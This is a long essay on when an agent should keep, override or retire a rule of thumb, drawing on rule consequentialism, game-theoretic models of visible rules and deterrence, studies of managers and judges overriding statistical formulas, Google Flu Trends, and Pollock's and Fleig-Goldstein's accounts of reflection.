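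*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites a case in which a man on a desert island promises a dying friend to give the friend's money to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man could secretly give it to a hospital, which would do more good with it. If promises matter only because of their effects, it is hard to see why he should keep this one.

*The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* answers that rule consequentialism is a second-order theory, based on a view about the point of morality, that can decide between other moral theories instead of competing with them. That may help with promises, but it doesn't help much with the recognition rule, because the traveller's only reason to care about that rule is that it gives her right answers.

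A better reply for heuristics is that Smart describes an agent who knows that breaking the rule is better, whereas real agents only judge that it is, and they can be mistaken. Suppose the traveller feels sure that recognition is wrong about 20 of 100 pairs on an ordinary list, but it is actually wrong about only 8 of those 20. If she overrides it each time, she corrects 8 answers and spoils 12, so her score falls from 80 to 76. She would do better never to override it, even though she would then accept some answers that she correctly believes are wrong.

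This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the agent is bad at spotting exceptions. If 12 of the 20 suspicions were right, she would get 4 more answers right by acting on them. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes Smart's main point, because it gives no reason to keep a rule when the agent actually knows that breaking it is better and the choice has no further effects.

### When the best rule changes

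The argument for continuing to follow a rule depends on that rule being the best one for the cases the agent will face, and evidence that the environment has changed casts doubt on this. Aumann's other main example shows what can happen to an agent that can't respond to such evidence. In an unpublished experiment from about 1985, the entomologist Andreas Bertsch put nectar in blue artificial flowers but not in yellow ones, and young bees learned to visit the blue ones. He then moved the nectar to the yellow flowers. The bees kept going to the blue flowers until they starved.

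Aumann's explanation is that bees can learn which flowers to visit only early in life. In nature, flowers that gave nectar in the bees' first weeks usually keep giving it, so always visiting the flowers they learned about is a good rule. In Bertsch's field, the rule failed on every visit after the switch. A bee that could understand this would need a new rule, even if it were committed to following the best rule instead of choosing each act on its merits.

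*A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) limits the claim in a similar way. It holds that evolved rules usually work well but may work poorly in exceptional or contrived situations, and Aumann (2025) repeats this view in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*. This helps explain why people have the rules they have, but it doesn't justify following a rule once the exceptional situation has become normal for the agent. Aumann seems to agree. He jokes that his fellow economist Reinhard Selten carried an umbrella even in the Negev desert in summer. A visitor might not bother to change such a habit, but Aumann expects that someone who had picked it up unconsciously and then moved to Israel would probably update it.

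The traveller can make the same adjustment. Suppose she learns that from now on 70% of her pairs will come from disaster lists. Geography becomes the better method above 57%, so if she has to choose one rule for all her lists, using geography is now the rule-rational choice.

She could do better with a conditional rule, such as "use recognition unless someone trustworthy warns me about the list, and then use geography". If nine in ten warnings are true, geography does better than recognition on the pairs with warnings, so the conditional rule is better than always using recognition. When a warning is misleading, following it will lose her some correct answers. But if acts are rational because they come from the best rule, heeding that warning is still rational. The argument that seemed to justify ignoring bad news about her rule can therefore justify acting on it.

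Some evidence that a rule is unreliable is too minor to justify changing it. If one pair in 1,000 comes from a disaster list, spotting those pairs and switching to geography would add only about 0.15 correct answers per 1,000 pairs. The traveller can reasonably leave the rule as it is, for the same reason that Aumann doesn't think about his seat belt.

### Rules that other people can see

An agent may have a further reason to keep its rule if other people respond to the rule as well as to individual acts. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, study this in a model with two players who will face one of several possible games. The model has two stages:

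1. Each player chooses which games to treat alike.
2. Chance selects a game. Each player learns how the other has grouped the games, and must act the same way in every game within one of his own groups.

A player can group two games together even when he sees that they differ. He may treat them alike on principle, like a seller who never bargains, however badly he needs the money. Heller and Winter look for equilibria, combinations of choices where neither player can gain by changing only his own. They interpret these as results of cultural learning, since few people plan their principles this carefully.

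In their first example, the players are equally likely to face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only he defects | Only the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so players who choose the best act in each game both defect and get 1. In the Stag Hunt, they can both cooperate and get 9, so they average at most 5 across the two games. Players who treat the games alike and always cooperate with each other get 9 every time. They also defect in both games against a partner who distinguishes between the games, so neither wants to start distinguishing between them.

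The arrangement works only if each player might notice what the other is doing. A player who secretly distinguishes the games gains 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or 0.25 on average. If his partner notices and defects, he loses 8.5 on average. He has no reason to cheat as long as his partner would notice at least one time in 35. If nobody could ever notice, no such arrangement would be stable, and the players would have to choose the best act in each game.

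Keeping a visible rule also gives no advantage when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Heller and Winter prove that in such games each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium. If the traveller competes in a two-person quiz where only the difference between the scores counts, she gains nothing from a reputation for using recognition.

Their explanation of the ultimatum game is more fragile. Suppose that half the time two people play that game with a dollar, and half the time the responder can reject the first offer and make a final one of her own. Players who treat both situations alike can settle on an even split. But if a responder has any chance of telling the situations apart without being noticed, she should take half a dollar in the first and hold out for the whole dollar in the second, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium.

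This makes it hard to justify refusing 20 marks in an anonymous experiment. Proposers can guess how people generally behave, and Heller and Winter cite a study suggesting that proposers know what responders in their own culture will accept. Responders as a group may therefore get better offers because so many refuse low ones, but an individual responder who anonymously accepts the 20 marks loses nothing by doing so.

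### A rule that deters rivals

A reputation for keeping a rule is most useful when it stops people from exploiting the agent. Suppose a shop's rule is to start a price war whenever a rival opens nearby. The following payoffs come from Heller and Winter's version of the chain-store game:

| Rival's choice | Shop's response | Shop gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | None needed | 5 | 1 |
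| Enter | Price war | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | Share the market | 2 | 2 |

Once a rival has entered, the shop would get 2 by sharing the market and nothing from a price war. A rival that expects a price war with probability r has an expected payoff of 2 × (1 − r) from entering. When r is above one half, this is less than the 1 it would get by staying out. A shop with a firm reputation for price wars therefore gets 5 for each rival it deters, whereas a shop that chooses the best act each time gets 2 for each rival that enters.

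The rule can be worth keeping even if it often fails. If a share e of rivals enter anyway, the shop averages 5 × (1 − e), which is more than 2 as long as e is below 60%. Each price war costs the shop 2, but each later rival it deters earns the shop an extra 3, so deterring one is enough to repay the cost.

A shop can't recover the cost of a price war against its last rival, so if everyone knows which rival is last, that rival will enter. Fighting the second-to-last rival would then achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In Heller and Winter's equilibrium, the shop avoids this by ignoring how many rivals remain.

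The shop's reputation also keeps its value if nobody knows when the last rival will come. If each rival has a probability h of being the last, an average of (1 − h)/h more will follow. Supposing that one lapse would ruin the shop's reputation for good, a price war is worth it when

3 × (1 − h)/h > 2, that is, when h < 0.6.

A shop that expects many more rivals should therefore keep its rule, and one that is about to close should share the market.

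Being predictable can also be a weakness. Thorstad notes that his verdicts on the hotel booking might change if the website were designed to profit from satisficers. If its operator knows that a customer takes the first suitable room under $150, the operator can charge her $149 for a room that would otherwise sell for $100. Her rule does not deter the operator, so she has no strategic reason to keep it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a broader worry about opponents who respond to simple rules. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, quote his remark that "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". They reply that opponents are often so hard to predict that a simple rule may do better than elaborate reasoning about them. They discuss a large computer tournament, but its games were one-shot, so no opponent could learn a rule from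 earlier rounds and exploit it.

Trouble can also arise when both sides try to bind themselves. The article *ultimatum game* considers self-modifying artificial agents dividing $10. If the proposer always gave in to a responder that had made itself unable to accept less than $9, responders would make themselves that way. If neither gives in, both get nothing. The article reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal suggestion that a responder who considers $5 each fair should accept worse offers only some of the time. If the proposer tries to keep $8, for example, the responder should accept slightly less than 5/8 of the time. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half, and the two still divide the money in some of the cases where they disagree about what is fair.

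### Faked evidence that a rule has failed

When a rule deters people, they can benefit by persuading the agent that follows it that it no longer works. The simplest defence is to trust evidence less when it comes from someone who would gain if the agent believed it. Suppose the traveller's opponent in the quiz tells her that she has a disaster list. She should switch to geography only if the probability that he is right is above her threshold of 57%. She should therefore switch if the warning comes from a friend whose warnings are true nine times in ten, but keep using recognition if an opponent's warnings are true only four times in ten.

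The shop has a harder problem, because its policy affects how much fake evidence it will receive. In this version of the deterrence game, one rival in five is committed, meaning it will enter whatever the shop does. Price wars can't deter these rivals, so the shop should share the market with them if it can identify them. A committed rival can show a signed lease and a letter from its bank, but an ordinary rival can forge them. If the shop believes the forgeries, the ordinary rival gets 2 from entering instead of 1 from staying out, so forging is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 1.

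| Shop's policy | Forgery costs more than 1 | Forgery costs less than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price war against every entrant | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Share the market with anyone who has documents | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The figures are the shop's average payoffs per rival. If the shop always starts a price war, the four in five rivals that are ordinary stay out, and the shop averages 0.8 × 5 = 4 whether or not they could forge documents. If it trusts documents and forgery is expensive, it also gets 2 from each committed rival, which raises the average to 4.4. But if forgery is cheap, every rival enters with documents and the shop averages only 2.

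The shop should therefore respond to this evidence only if it is hard to fake. If a share s of the ordinary rivals can easily forge documents, trusting documents gives the shop an average of 4.4 − 2.4s, which is better than ignoring them only if s is less than one sixth. A good past record isn't enough to show that s is that low, because earlier rivals had no reason to forge documents if the shop ignored them.

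If the shop can check documents reliably at a cost of k, it can share the market with committed rivals and start a price war against forgers. When ordinary rivals know this, they stay out and don't forge documents. The shop then averages 4.4 − 0.2k, which is better than ignoring documents if a check costs less than 2. But once forgery has stopped, every check will confirm that the documents are real, so each one will seem like a waste of money. A shop that decided about each check separately would stop checking, and rivals who noticed would start forging again.

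## Overriding a good rule in a single case

An agent may do better to keep a rule in cases where it looks wrong, even when nobody else can see what rule the agent follows, because people often misjudge which cases are exceptions. Some exceptions are obvious, though. In an example that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema each week. This week it predicts that he will go, but we know he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

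No formula can include every rare event that might matter, so it makes sense to allow some overrides, in which an agent sets aside a rule's output in one case but keeps the rule. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call it absurd to say that one should never depart from a successful formula. But they worry about selective defection, the policy of following a rule except where one thinks one has found an exception. They argue that people who do this find more exceptions than there really are, and so do worse than if they had always followed the rule.

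### When an exception pays

If all errors cost the same, overriding pays only if the agent is right more often than the rule among the cases it overrides. The effect on its overall success rate is

change = o × (a − r)

Here o is the share of all cases in which the agent overrides the rule, a is the agent's success rate in those cases, and r is the rule's success rate in the same cases. For the traveller who acts on 20 suspicions in 100 pairs and is right about only 8 of them, o is 0.2, a is 0.4 and r is 0.6, so overriding lowers her overall accuracy by 4 percentage points. When there are only two possible answers, as here, the agent must be right in more than half of its overrides to gain anything.

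This formula doesn't include the rule's overall success rate. The cinema rule may be right 95 times in 100 and still be wrong almost every time the man has a broken leg.

Bishop and Trout argue that when a rule is more reliable than a person and the two disagree, the rule is more likely to be right. For yes-or-no questions, this is true of all the disagreements between the rule and the person taken together. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, an expert is right in 70, and they disagree on 30. The formula must then be right in 20 of the 30 and the expert in 10. If the expert overrides the formula every time they disagree, every final answer is her own, so only 70 are right.

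She might instead override the rule only in the five cases where she is most confident. If she is right in four of them, the score rises to 83, and if she is right in only two, it falls to 79. So the argument counts against overriding the rule at every disagreement, but it doesn't show that a few well-chosen exceptions would do harm.

Evidence justifies an exception only if it is strong enough to reverse the rule's prediction. Suppose the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1, and broken legs are 50 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go. Learning that his leg is broken changes the odds to 9 to 50, or a 15% chance of going. If we learn instead that he looked tired this morning, and looking tired is twice as common among people who stay in, the odds fall to 9 to 2. He still has an 82% chance of going, so we should make the same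 prediction with less confidence. If the formula already takes account of how tired he is, we shouldn't change our confidence at all.

The condition for overriding a rule changes when some errors are worse than others. MacIver (2011) considers a formula for choosing which patients with a possible heart attack to admit. He suggests letting doctors admit extra patients but not turn away anyone the formula selects. Every heart attack patient the formula selects is still admitted, and the doctors may catch some it missed. This can save lives even if the doctors make more errors than the formula. If missing a heart attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, an extra admission is worthwhile whenever the patient has more than about a 5% chance of having one. The hospital must have room, because otherwise the extra patients would take places from others.

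### Experts and formulas

In 1954 Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In 1996 he and William Grove reported on 136 such studies, covering subjects like medical diagnosis, parole violations and bankruptcy. The experts always had at least as much information as the formulas, and often more. According to Bishop and Trout, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equally accurate in 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. Aegisdottir (2006) analysed 67 studies from 56 years of research and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample.

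These studies compare an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't directly test overriding the formula in selected cases. Such overrides could still improve accuracy, even when the expert and the formula are equally accurate. If each is right in 75 of 100 cases but they disagree on 30, each is right in 15 of those 30. Someone who could tell which 15 the formula got wrong, and overrode it only in those, would be right in 90 cases.

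In other studies, researchers gave people a formula's predictions and let them change any they thought were wrong. *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) cites three such studies, published between 1966 and 1984, and reports that the experts did worse than if they had just used the formula. Some researchers had told people beforehand that the formula was more reliable than experts. It usually made no difference whether the people making the changes were experts.

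People also do worse when they depart from their own usual way of judging. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who used personality test results to judge whether patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. He built a formula for each psychologist that imitated their judgements, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When those 26 psychologists disagreed with their formulas, they were therefore wrong more often than right.

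Confidence is a poor guide to when departing from a rule is justified. Bishop and Trout describe a 1977 experiment in which people answered questions about the most frequent causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. An expert who feels almost certain that she has found an exception may therefore often be wrong.

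Experience doesn't reliably correct this. Thomas Gilovich asked football bettors to record their thoughts about the results. They spent more time on their losses than on their wins, but tended to explain the losses as flukes. An expert can likewise remember every override that went wrong and still think her judgement was sound each time.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is a field study of overrides at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

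Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the firms spent weeks training people and half the workers left within about three months.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues could also measure output per hour at a subset of the firms, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

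Hoffman and colleagues also made a comparison that comes closer to testing the override condition. They compared applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants whom managers had chosen first. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with the reds chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

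The study wasn't an experiment, and its data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would wrongly show an exception. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The applicants hired later may also have been better than those who were never hired, which would make the managers' first choices look worse. The evidence is still strong that many of these overrides were mistakes, because good exceptions should have led to longer stays.

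### Judges who overrode a risk score

Courts provide a harder test because judges may know important facts that a formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw both the score and the recommendation but made the final decision.

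A judge who disagrees with the algorithm may be stricter or more lenient, which doesn't make her better or worse at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate in that group with the rate among the 70% the algorithm rated lowest risk.

Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate how often all the defendants in a given range of scores would have misbehaved if released. The results depend partly on extrapolation, but they were similar under several estimation methods and definitions of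 misconduct.

On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about the same amount of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm didn't have seems to have set them apart. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The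 weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they became more likely to detain other defendants whose observable risk was low.

Other influences on judges have little to do with the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in which adding recommendations to the algorithm's predictions changed judges' decisions, even when the predictions stayed the same. A recommendation that contains no new information about a defendant gives the judge no reason to change her mind about the risk.

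The successful minority shows that overriding the rule can improve results, but it gives an individual judge little reason to trust her own exceptions. Without other evidence, she should put her chance of belonging to that minority at about 10%. To find out more, she needs to record her overrides and check how they turn out.

Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and skilled people are right in 60% of their overrides while everyone else is right in 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that a person is skilled by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If her odds start at 1 to 9, she needs six more successes than failures before she is more likely than not to be skilled. A record of 13 successes and 7 failures would be just enough to justify continuing to override. A judge can't easily keep such a record, because she never learns whether the people she detained would have misbehaved.

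### Exceptions that rest on a theory

Bishop and Trout allow one exception to their warning about selective defection. An expert may improve on a formula by departing from it when she has a theory with a good record of its own that supports doing so, especially if the theory uses a cue that the formula leaves out. The broken leg fits this description. We don't need a record of past overrides to know that a man with his leg in plaster will find it hard to get to the cinema.

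We can explain why some formulas succeed but not others. Doctors can estimate how far a prostate cancer has spread by combining a blood test, a tissue score, a scan and the patient's age. They understand well why the first three are informative, which helps them recognise when one of these signs might mislead. A rule for predicting marital happiness subtracts how often a couple fight from how often they make love. It has done well in several studies, but without a tested explanation of its success, it is hard to say which couples should be exceptions.

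Even a good theory doesn't always justify an override. An expert may apply it badly or give too much weight to the factor it identifies. If she can state the factor clearly, researchers can usually add it to the formula, and Bishop and Trout expect the revised formula to be at least as reliable as she is. For example, a clinic that often sees patients with broken legs should include that factor in its formula rather than rely on each doctor to remember it.

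Bishop and Trout also defend using a formula in places where nobody has tested it. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which combines twelve facts about an offender to predict further violence. Researchers developed it with Canadian psychiatric patients, and it later worked for other groups. If we had to predict violence among offenders in India and had no time to test the guide there, Bishop and Trout would still prefer it to unaided judgement because it has done better in similar settings, though they admit that neither may be any good in India.

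This is a good reply to someone who only feels that India is different, since that feeling doesn't show that her own judgement will work any better there. But it wouldn't justify keeping the guide if the guide's predictions for Indian offenders had already been wrong much more often than an available alternative's.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a formula that did go wrong. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google designed it to predict the figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, compiles from surveillance reports across the country.

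Google's flu estimates were wrong during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but two sources disagree about the direction of the error. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* reports that the system underestimated the spread of flu that summer, and that Google then updated it for the first time. Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* describes a dramatic overestimate, probably because fear of a pandemic changed what people searched for.

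The updates didn't solve the problem. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, the journal *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the system was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC estimated. Google updated the system three times in all and shut it down in 2015.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends, including its updated versions, with a recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of flu-related visits will be the same as in the most recent observation. Over the period from March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was more accurate overall, even though it used only one number.

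For example, suppose the true share of visits rises from 2% to 3% and then to 4% over three weeks, while news reports make people search for flu twice as often as they otherwise would. The recency heuristic uses the latest figure each week, so it predicts 2% and 3% for the second and third weeks, one point too low each time. A model that still assumes the old relationship between searches and illness predicts 6% and 8%. Its estimates will stay about twice as high as they should be until searches return to normal or someone corrects the model.

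The recency heuristic is always late when flu rises or falls, and it can't warn of an outbreak before the figures show one. In *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues develop a second heuristic that also uses the latest trend. Their original result shows that Google's system was a poor choice when such a simple alternative was available, but it doesn't show that either heuristic is the best way to forecast flu.

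### Retiring a rule

Someone who distrusted the system's estimate for one week because it looked too high would have been in much the same position as the judges. She would have needed to be right more often than the system in the weeks she picked. But the CDC's figures also let people check every week's estimate, including those that had looked reasonable, and so measure the system's overall accuracy.

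A fair check compares Google's system with an alternative, because flu may have become harder to predict. Bit by Bit recommends comparing any forecast with a simple baseline. If the system and the recency heuristic were equally good, each would be closer to the truth in about half of all weeks. If the weeks were also independent, the system would have only about a 2% chance of being less accurate in 15 or more weeks out of 20. But a surge of worried searches can distort the system's estimates for many weeks in a row, so 15 losses might reflect one temporary problem. Losses over several flu seasons would be much better evidence that the system had stopped working.

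The check should cover all cases or a random sample. If the traveller looks up only the answers that seem wrong to her, she will find a high share of errors even on an ordinary list, because she has picked the cases where the rule most likely failed.

A measured fall in a rule's success rate can justify dropping the rule even if nobody knows why it is failing. If the traveller has looked up 200 randomly chosen pairs from her new list and found that recognition was right in only 90, she should stop using it on that list. Overriding a rule in a single case needs more explanation because there are usually no results to support the override. If she has a vague feeling that one famous city is small, she should normally keep the rule's answer.

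Exceptions can also add up to evidence about the environment. One city that is famous for a disaster may justify overriding the rule once, but if the traveller keeps finding such cities, she should test the rule on the whole list instead of treating each city as a separate exception.

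## What reflection adds and whether it should have the last word

To test a rule or make an exception to it, an agent must be able to think about the rule as well as use it. Bertsch's bees starved because they couldn't consider whether their rule still worked. Pollock argues that an agent that can think about its rules should let its reasoning overrule any rule of thumb, provided it has time to reason.

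### Quick and inflexible modules

In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock divides thinking into reasoning and what he calls quick and inflexible modules. Reasoning is slow because it goes one step at a time, with each new belief resting on earlier ones. A module produces a belief without steps the thinker can observe. When someone catches a baseball or jumps out of the way of a bus, a built-in module estimates the object's path almost at once, without her having to calculate it.

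Modules are fast because evolution or a designer has built into them assumptions about the environment and calculations that suit those assumptions. The mechanism for catching balls assumes that nothing will interfere with the ball's flight. If the ball is about to hit a telephone pole, that assumption is false and the estimate is useless. A fielder who sees the pole can work this out, but she has no better estimate and, as Pollock notes, has to wait until she sees the ball's new direction. An agent can therefore tell by reasoning that a rule is about to fail and still have nothing to replace it with.

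Pollock thinks modules do far more than track moving objects. Citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, he holds that they carry out most everyday reasoning about probabilities and most generalising from experience. His lecture slides, *Rational Agents*, also list "the familiarity heuristic", which sounds similar to the recognition rule. In *Planning Agents*, he classes machine learning as a module too, because it can be fast only if the environment meets certain conditions.

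### Why reasoning should overrule the modules

Pollock's case for the authority of reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A module works only where its assumptions hold, whereas reasoning can in principle deal with any situation.
2. An agent that has both needs reasoning to handle cases that no module covers, and to correct modules when they go wrong.
3. Reasoning can correct a module only if it prevails when the two conflict.
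4. So reasoning should have overall control in a rational agent.

He adds that we can judge a process as rational or irrational only if the thinker can observe it in herself. She can observe the belief a module produces, but not how the module works. She can also observe whether she accepts that belief after thinking about it, so rational norms can apply at that point. On this view, the traveller is irrational if she works out that recognition will fail on her list and relies on it anyway, but not just because recognition comes to mind first.

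Reasoning seldom needs to use this authority. Pollock says people accept what their modules tell them unless they have an explicit reason not to, and he doubts any agent could survive in a hostile world by reasoning alone.

His argument shows that reasoning is more flexible than modules, but not that it is more accurate. If the traveller reasons from geography about every pair on an ordinary list, and follows that reasoning whenever it conflicts with recognition, her score falls from 80 in 100 to 60.

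Pollock's own work suggests a reply. In his account of OSCAR, reasons have different strengths, which in a well-designed agent reflect how reliable each kind of inference is. When two reasons conflict, the agent should accept the conclusion with the stronger reason. If the traveller takes account of her success rates, she will see that recognition gives her a stronger reason than geography does, and she will conclude that she should follow recognition. Reasoning can thus have the last word on whether to use a rule without replacing the rule's answers. This version of Pollock's claim is more plausible, but it requires the agent to have some evidence about how reliable its reasoning is.

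### What a track record leaves out

An agent can learn to drop a failing rule just by counting how often the rule succeeds. By reflecting, the agent can also explain why the rule works and therefore predict where it will fail.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) uses Pythagoras's theorem as an example. An engineer can rely on the theorem because it has always worked, or she can follow a proof of it.

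Understanding the proof of Pythagoras' theorem helps when conditions change, because the proof assumes a flat surface. A triangle on the Earth's surface could have one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other. The two sides that meet at the pole are each about 10,000 km long and form a right angle, so the theorem gives about 14,100 km for the third side, but that side is also about 10,000 km long. A surveyor who has only measured fields could have a perfect record with the theorem and no hint of this problem, but she could predict it if she understood the proof.

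An explanation can save the traveller from mistakes in the same way. If she knows how news coverage affects which names she recognises, she can switch to geography as soon as she learns where the names came from, instead of waiting until she has made several errors. On average, she would get about three more of the first 20 pairs right. She can also predict that recognition will work badly on a list of villages famous as film locations, even if she has never seen such a list.

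Explanations can be wrong. If the traveller thinks recognition works because large cities have more memorable names, she will trust it on the disaster list as much as on any other. She should test her explanation by checking its predictions, just as Bishop and Trout want a theory to have a good record before anyone uses it to justify an exception.

Nobody can investigate the grounds for everything they believe. Hila holds that people should understand the grounds for what they do in their own areas of competence, and that elsewhere they should at least keep evaluating how reliable their sources are. Hila also accepts that reflection is possible only because perception, memory and attention are already reliable. Even the most reflective agent therefore depends on processes it has not checked.

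### Objections to reflection

Reflection takes time. A pedestrian who stops to consider whether she is good at judging the speed of buses may get run over. Pollock allows for this by giving authority to reasoning only when there is time for it, and even then its conclusions are provisional.

Reasoning also needs shortcuts. In a puzzle Pollock devised, a player faces 300 blocks on a table and has 300 turns. On each turn she can pay $2 to press a button that makes a robot arm try to remove a particular block, and she earns $100 for each block it removes. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes those only one time in ten, but it always removes the others. Between turns she can pay $1 to look at the table, but she can't see which blocks are greasy. Most people quickly see that she should press each button once and never look. Yet a complete description of the problem would need more than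 2^300 probabilities, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. People who solve the puzzle must be leaving nearly all of this out. Thinking about whether to trust a heuristic usually involves other heuristics that can also fail.

Requiring reflection to approve every rule could also lead to a regress, like the one about methods for choosing methods, because reflection would need approval too. The agent can avoid this by trusting its methods until it has a reason to doubt them, but it can't trust everything this way. Pollock imagines that the belief that there are 312,642 redheads in New Zealand pops into Jones's head. Jones has no reason to doubt it, but he isn't justified in believing it.

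The traveller's sense that one city is larger can also just pop into her head. She differs from Jones in that judgements of this kind have usually been right. A good track record can therefore give an agent a reason to trust a rule by default, even if the agent has never reflected on why the rule works.

Reflection may also just produce excuses. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that people who examine their beliefs often find reasons for what they already think, and become more confident without becoming more accurate. If the traveller would have found an equally convincing defence of the opposite answer, her defence of this one is no evidence that it is right. Agolli uses the term "echo" for a self-assessment in which the agent approves whatever it has already concluded. The agent can't learn from an echo whether its conclusions are right, because it would also approve them if they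 were wrong.

### The capacity to change strategy

Someone who can explain why a rule is failing may still keep using it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, therefore proposes judging agents by whether they change what they do.

He starts from the idea that a strategy is best only relative to a goal, an environment and the agent's constraints, such as its memory or computing speed. An agent has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity toward a goal if it uses whichever available strategy is best as its constraints change. Suppose a chess program has the best heuristic for looking five moves ahead. If it gains enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead but keeps that heuristic when another would be better, it lacks the capacity in this respect. An agent can have the capacity for some changes in its constraints and not others.

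Fleig-Goldstein holds that information can change an agent's constraints, because receiving it alters the agent's internal state. He thinks it is a clear failure for an agent to continue with a strategy despite repeated evidence that it doesn't work, especially if the agent has had chances to revise it. For example, many image generators used to draw an elephant when asked for a room without one. When users pointed this out, the programs often apologised and drew another elephant. He notes that newer generators handle such requests better but still have similar problems.

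He argues that a meta-reflective capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm, and that only agents with strong enough commitments are responsible for their failures. Whether a failure deserves blame depends on what caused it, and mostly on whether the agent could reasonably have improved in that respect. A driver who misses a change in the speed limit has an excuse if another car was overtaking her dangerously at the time. If she was upset about work, she deserves a fine but can keep her licence. If she was drunk, and is caught drunk at the wheel twice more, she should lose her licence.

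We can judge the traveller in a similar way. If nobody has warned her, she has an excuse. If she ignores her friend's warning once because she is distracted, we can blame her and still trust her next time. But if she ignores every warning, however often they turn out to be true, we should doubt that she can judge when to use her rule. On this account, an agent that is able to change a rule is responsible for keeping it.

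Fleig-Goldstein's proposal doesn't require an agent to understand why its rule works. He accepts that even a stream that finds a new way around an obstacle might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. An agent that reweighted its methods with the fixed-share algorithm might adapt well to many changes without knowing what had gone wrong. His test is useful for detecting flexibility, but an agent could pass it without any reflective justification for its choices.

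### Which habits are feasible

Ideally, an agent would drop its conclusion when a warning is accurate and keep it when the warning is misleading. Maria Lasonen Aarnio, whose views Agolli discusses, thinks people normally can't do this. She evaluates a disposition, a tendency to respond a certain way across many situations, by how often it leads to successes such as true belief or knowledge, compared with other dispositions the person could have had.

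If nine in ten warnings are accurate, someone who always gives up a conclusion after a warning does better than someone who never does. Someone who gave up only her mistaken conclusions would do better still, but she would have to respond to errors she hadn't noticed. Lasonen Aarnio gives the example of climbers who double-check their equipment. A climber can't make a habit of double-checking only when she has made a mistake, because if she knew when she had, she wouldn't need to check.

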